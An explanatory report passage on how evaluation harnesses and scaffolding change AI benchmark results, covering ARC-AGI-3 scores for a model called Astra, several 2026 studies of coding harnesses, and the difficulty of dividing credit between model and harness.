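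With reasoning switched off, the Provider Adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting really stopped Astra from reasoning privately, there was little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain must come from how the harness keeps the rest of the conversation.

OpenAI recommends testing its models with the settings it uses in its own products, since it trains its models to reread their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features designed for it. ARC Prize still thinks a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

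In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has passed the benchmark's test of building causal models of new environments and pursuing goals without instructions, but doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Because they have no random noise, they also test abduction very little, so a high score isn't evidence that Astra can answer counterfactual questions about noisy systems.

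ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, which let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, simulate combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together.

A harness can also contain a person's solution to a particular game. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and zero on an unfamiliar game. A high score with such a harness is weak evidence that the model can learn new rules.

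### Harnesses for programming

Changing the harness often makes much less difference than it did in ARC-AGI-3. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models on 45 hard software repairs in three popular coding harnesses, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. Changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 tasks in every run, whichever harness it used.

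Liu and Han found larger effects for some combinations of model and harness. On a bigger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably in part because OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue an answer that has reached the length limit. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of those other harnesses.

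The surrounding program can affect how many tokens a model uses much more than how often it succeeds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

On harder command-line work, the choice of harness can determine which model looks better. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks in two harnesses, OpenHands and PI. Claude solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, while Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. The scores count one run per task, but chance is unlikely to explain Claude's 17-task difference. If a rerun changed 13% of outcomes, as in the coding study, about eight tasks would change, and some of those changes would cancel out.

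Li and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how a harness reports failures. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a model may receive no response if a command hangs. Astra usually set its own limits. In ten matched pairs of runs, models initiated 180 of the 192 responses to failures, so the result usually depended on whether the harness gave them a usable error message. An error message gives the model evidence about the result of its action, and a harness that doesn't pass it on leaves the model with less to learn from.

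### Dividing the credit

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison changes both the model and the harness. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness adds about 55 points, and then switching Astra to the Provider Adapter adds another 37. The two shares might be quite different if the harness were changed first, but calculating them would require Sol's score on the same games in the Provider Adapter.

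In ACED-QUERY, Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 9 points when both have data and code, and by 53 in the modular design. Switching to the modular design raises Opus's score by 8 points and lowers Astra's by 36. The effects of the model and the scaffold depend so heavily on each other that no single number can describe either one's contribution.

It is also unclear which feature of the modular design hurts Astra, because the design changes the prompts, the number of calls and the flow of information between stages at once. Changing the instructions alone can matter, as with the purchase limit and the written procedure in the previous section. The tests of history and budget in ACED-REPAIR are better controlled, since each changes one setting and keeps the worlds, the grader and the rest of the prompt the same.

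Even so, full history may have helped Astra make better use of the results it already had, or it may have led Astra to choose better experiments. Researchers could test this by taking the experiments Astra chose in a standard run and showing it all the results together just before it answers. If acceptance rises to the full-history level, Astra had collected enough evidence but couldn't keep track of it. If acceptance stays lower, full history probably also improved its choice of experiments.
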